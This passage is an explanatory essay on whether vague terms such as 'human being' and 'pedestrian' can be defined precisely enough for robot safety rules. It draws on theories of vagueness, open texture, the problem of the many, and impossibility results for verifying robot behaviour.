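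Diana Raffman, a philosopher who works on vagueness, argues that ordinary usage lets speakers stop applying a vague word at any of several points. In a series of ever younger ballerinas, a competent speaker could stop applying "old" at 33, 32 or 31.5. None of these points is compulsory, so the choice is arbitrary but not mistaken. If "human" works the same way, a well-placed line is consistent with the word's meaning, though not required by it.

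So vagueness undermines only the claim that one line is uniquely correct. A definition can be adequate by matching what its users intend, whereas the argument against the engineer relied on the assumption that it must match the meaning of "human being" exactly. If everyone concerned agrees to treat day 14 as the line for a particular robot, a definition with that line is adequate for them. If they don't agree, the obstacle is their moral disagreement, which would remain even if the term "human being" were precise.

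The engineer shouldn't expect a survey to reveal the line either. Raffman and two psychologists asked people to classify a series of colours that changed gradually from blue to green. Once people had switched from "blue" to "green", they tended to keep saying "green" when they went back along the series, even for shades they had just called blue. Where they switched therefore depended partly on which direction they were going.

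A line drawn by decree also needs sufficiently precise terms. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) locates precise terms in the languages of logic and mathematics. The number 1,209,600 is precise, but "seconds after fertilisation" isn't, because fertilisation takes a day and the clock could start at any point during it. In a laboratory, the engineer can start the clock when a technician scans the dish after adding the sperm. The remaining vagueness is then far too small to affect what the robot does.

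### Can anyone know that an outer bound is wide enough?

An outer bound seems to avoid the problem because it works on every theory in the table. The coverage premise is that every human meets the bound. On Williamson's theory, this is true if the bound extends past the hidden line. On Fine's, it is true if the bound includes everything that is human on at least one acceptable line. If truth has degrees, the premise is completely true if the bound includes everything human to a degree above 0. If Unger is right, it is trivially true because there are no humans. The safety premise doesn't contain the word "human", so the robot would still protect Ana whether or not she counts as human.

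But the bound has to include every disputed case, and "disputed" is also vague. Twilight lies between day and night, and it is just as hard to say when twilight begins as when night does. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. If no sharp line separates the disputed cases from the rest, it may seem that nobody can know that a bound includes them all.

A generous bound doesn't need to follow the exact edge of a vague category. Anyone with a map can know that all of Mount Everest lies within 100 kilometres of its summit, even though nobody can say which millimetre of slope is the last that belongs to the mountain. The engineer can likewise know that her bound is wide enough without knowing where the disputed cases begin, as long as it lies well beyond them.

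Williamson's account of ignorance supports this reply, because he denies knowledge only to people who are too close to the line. Suppose an hour is far enough. If the bound begins an hour before the earliest disputed case, the engineer can know that it is wide enough. She likewise needs a second hour to know that she knows, and a third to know that as well. For 24 levels of knowledge, the bound would have to begin a day before that case.

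Some theories cast doubt on the bound. Sainsbury thinks that vague concepts have no boundaries at all, and that falling under one is like being drawn towards a magnetic pole, whose pull weakens with distance but has no edge. If "human" is like that, a useful bound can leave out only things whose claim to be human is negligible, and somebody has to judge what counts as negligible. But Crispin Wright and others think that higher-order vagueness is an illusion. If they are right, the engineer needs a smaller margin.

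A generous bound has practical drawbacks. The table shows how it would affect a robot that works in a fertility clinic.

| What the bound includes | What the robot may no longer discard |
|---|---|
| cells in which the two parents' chromosomes have combined | embryos |
| any egg that a sperm has entered | also eggs in which fertilisation began but failed |
| any egg that has been in a dish with sperm | also eggs that no sperm entered |
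| any living human cell | also blood samples and biopsies |

The narrowest bound starts too late, because some people would count the cell as a human being several hours earlier. Including every egg that has been in a dish with sperm leaves ample margin, and the clinic could still function if people discarded the eggs. Including every living human cell would stop most of a hospital laboratory's work. The workshop arm never handles cells in dishes, so the extra margin would not restrict its work.

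### Cases that nobody foresaw

Even if the engineer has drawn a line through every series she can think of, something new could still turn up that her definition doesn't settle. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture. In 1945 he wrote that "Every description stretches, as it were, into a horizon of open possibilities". One of his examples was a creature that looks, talks and behaves like a man but is only a hand's span tall. Most people have never needed to decide whether such a creature would be a man.

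Unlike vagueness, open texture doesn't require a gradual series of cases. A word's definition could draw a sharp line among all known cases and still not settle whether the word applies to a new one. In 2023, for instance, researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew structures from human stem cells, without sperm or an egg, that closely resembled a 14-day-old embryo. A definition based on the number of seconds since fertilisation can't classify these structures, because no fertilisation took place.

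The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to laws, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly bans cars, but Hart asked whether it also bans bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Today a park keeper might have to decide about a delivery robot, which nobody had in mind when Hart published the example in 1958. Hart thought that most rules have a core of clear cases and that judges have to use discretion outside it.

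Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that a rule can give the wrong result even in core cases. He imagined residents who want to put a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but banning it would serve no purpose. A judge can consider the rule's purpose, but a proof checker can only check the formula. The engineer therefore has to anticipate such cases or accept that the robot will get them wrong.

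Open texture doesn't prevent a complete definition. If the robot protects everything that isn't on a list of exempt objects, its rule already covers things that nobody has imagined. The stem-cell structure isn't on the list, so the robot protects it. The same default will stop the arm from clamping a new type of crate until someone adds it to the list. But the engineer can't guarantee that people will agree with the default once they see the new case.

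Somebody therefore has to review new cases as they arise. The philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson argues that a judge is no better than anyone else at telling whether a truly borderline case is drunk driving, but that a judge who knows what the legislators wanted may be better at deciding whether to count it as drunk driving. For the same reason, the engineer should send new cases to people who know what the robot's rule is meant to achieve, rather than to people who are good at labelling photographs.

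### How many people are at the bench?

Even when Ana is obviously human, it is unclear exactly which cells belong to her. Some of her skin cells are coming loose, and there may be no clear answer to whether each one is still part of her. With 1,000 such cells, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to include or exclude them, which gives about 10³⁰¹ slightly different collections of cells. Each collection has two arms and a beating heart, and none is a better candidate for being Ana than the others.

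This is the problem of the many, which Unger published in 1980. *Too Many Cats* (Jones 2010) explains his conclusion that wherever there seems to be one human, there are really many millions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* sets out the alternatives. Unger's own solution was that none of the collections is a human. A supervaluationist can say that exactly one of them is, although it isn't settled which. On Williamson's approach, exactly one is a human, but nobody can know which.

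The protective rule works under any of these answers except Unger's. The collections share nearly all their cells, so the arm can't crush one without crushing the others. If the engineer's model includes all of them, the rule protects each one, and Ana is as safe as before.

Rules that count people are more fragile. Suppose a rescue robot goes to whichever room contains more humans, and its model counts each possible collection of cells as a separate human. One room has 500 people with 1,000 loose cells each. The other has only Ben, who is sunburnt and has 1,010. His ten extra loose cells give him 1,024 times as many collections as each of the others, so the robot would count him as more humans than all 500 combined and go to him.

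Lewis suggested that people usually count things by ignoring those that almost coincide or overlap. Ben's collections all overlap, so he counts as one. But conjoined twins also overlap, so this method would count them as one person. C. S. Sutton's version handles them better, because she ignores only substantial overlap and also considers what role each thing plays. Seven terraced houses count as seven even though they share walls, and twins who share part of a body could count as two for the same reason. The engineer can have the model list one object per person and two for conjoined twins, and it doesn't matter which loose cells she includes.

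### A robot built to defeat its inspector

*Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) presents a further impossibility result, about whether an inspector can always tell if a robot will obey a given rule. The paper assumes that somebody has already stated the rule formally, so the result has nothing to do with the meaning of "human".

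Suppose that the inspector has a module that reads a robot's program and always predicts correctly whether its next action will obey the rule. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann design a robot that uses the module against itself. Imagine two arms that run the same program and can send each other the instruction "press" or "wait". Ben is lying under one of them, so only "wait" obeys the rule. Before sending anything, the other arm runs the module to predict what an arm with this program will send:

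- If the module predicts an instruction that obeys the rule, the arm sends "press".
- If the module predicts an instruction that breaks the rule, the arm sends "wait".

The module is wrong in both cases, so no module can be right about every robot. The proof applies to any rule that a robot could either keep or break in some situation, and to any module that always gives the same answer to the same question. For robots with unlimited memory, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also prove a result related to Rice's theorem. That theorem shows that no program can decide, for every other program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

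These results would hold even if "human" were as exact as "prime number". They show only that no single method works for all robots, including those designed to defeat it, so the engineer may still be able to prove that her particular arm is safe. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest limiting which programs a robot may run, which fits the plan of designing machines from the start to be provably safe.

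### Can anyone specify "pedestrian"?

Researchers who test self-driving cars often write that it may be impossible to specify completely what the cars must recognise. Salay and Czarnecki, crediting Spanfelner and colleagues, argue that a car has to recognise human categories such as "pedestrian", and cite evidence that people can specify such categories only partly with rules and also need examples. Hoss and colleagues report the same view and conclude that nobody can fully verify a car's perception either.

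So the claim rests on the psychology of categories, not on the sorites paradox, open texture, the problem of the many or the limits of computation. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a tradition of psychologists who argue that vague concepts depend on degrees of similarity, not on strict membership. For example, people find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and a woman walking along a pavement is presumably a more typical pedestrian than a man lying in the road.

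The fact that people judge by similarity is good evidence about how they recognise things, but weak evidence that no definition exists. In a 1983 study by the psychologists Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, people rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447. "Odd number" has an exact definition that both numbers meet equally well, so people can judge by similarity even when a complete definition is available.

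The philosophical arguments would support a more careful claim, that no total definition of "pedestrian" is likely to be the only correct one. The word is vague, since a cyclist becomes a pedestrian gradually as she gets off her bicycle, and it has open texture, since new kinds of scooter keep appearing. But that doesn't make a total definition unattainable, because a trained network already gives an answer for every image it receives, although the answer may be wrong. In practice, engineers have failed because of the grounding problem, the difficulty of connecting words like "leg" to pixels, which neither vagueness nor open texture explains.

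Hoss and colleagues' conclusion about verification therefore holds only for requirements that depend on recognising that something is a pedestrian, not for a requirement to stop for any obstacle. Salay and Czarnecki also note that if people can read how a classifier works, they can find bad logic in it without a specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians. For example, an ordinary person reading the logic would notice at once if it ignored people in wheelchairs. This method wouldn't work for embryos, because equally expert people disagree about whether an embryo counts as a human being.
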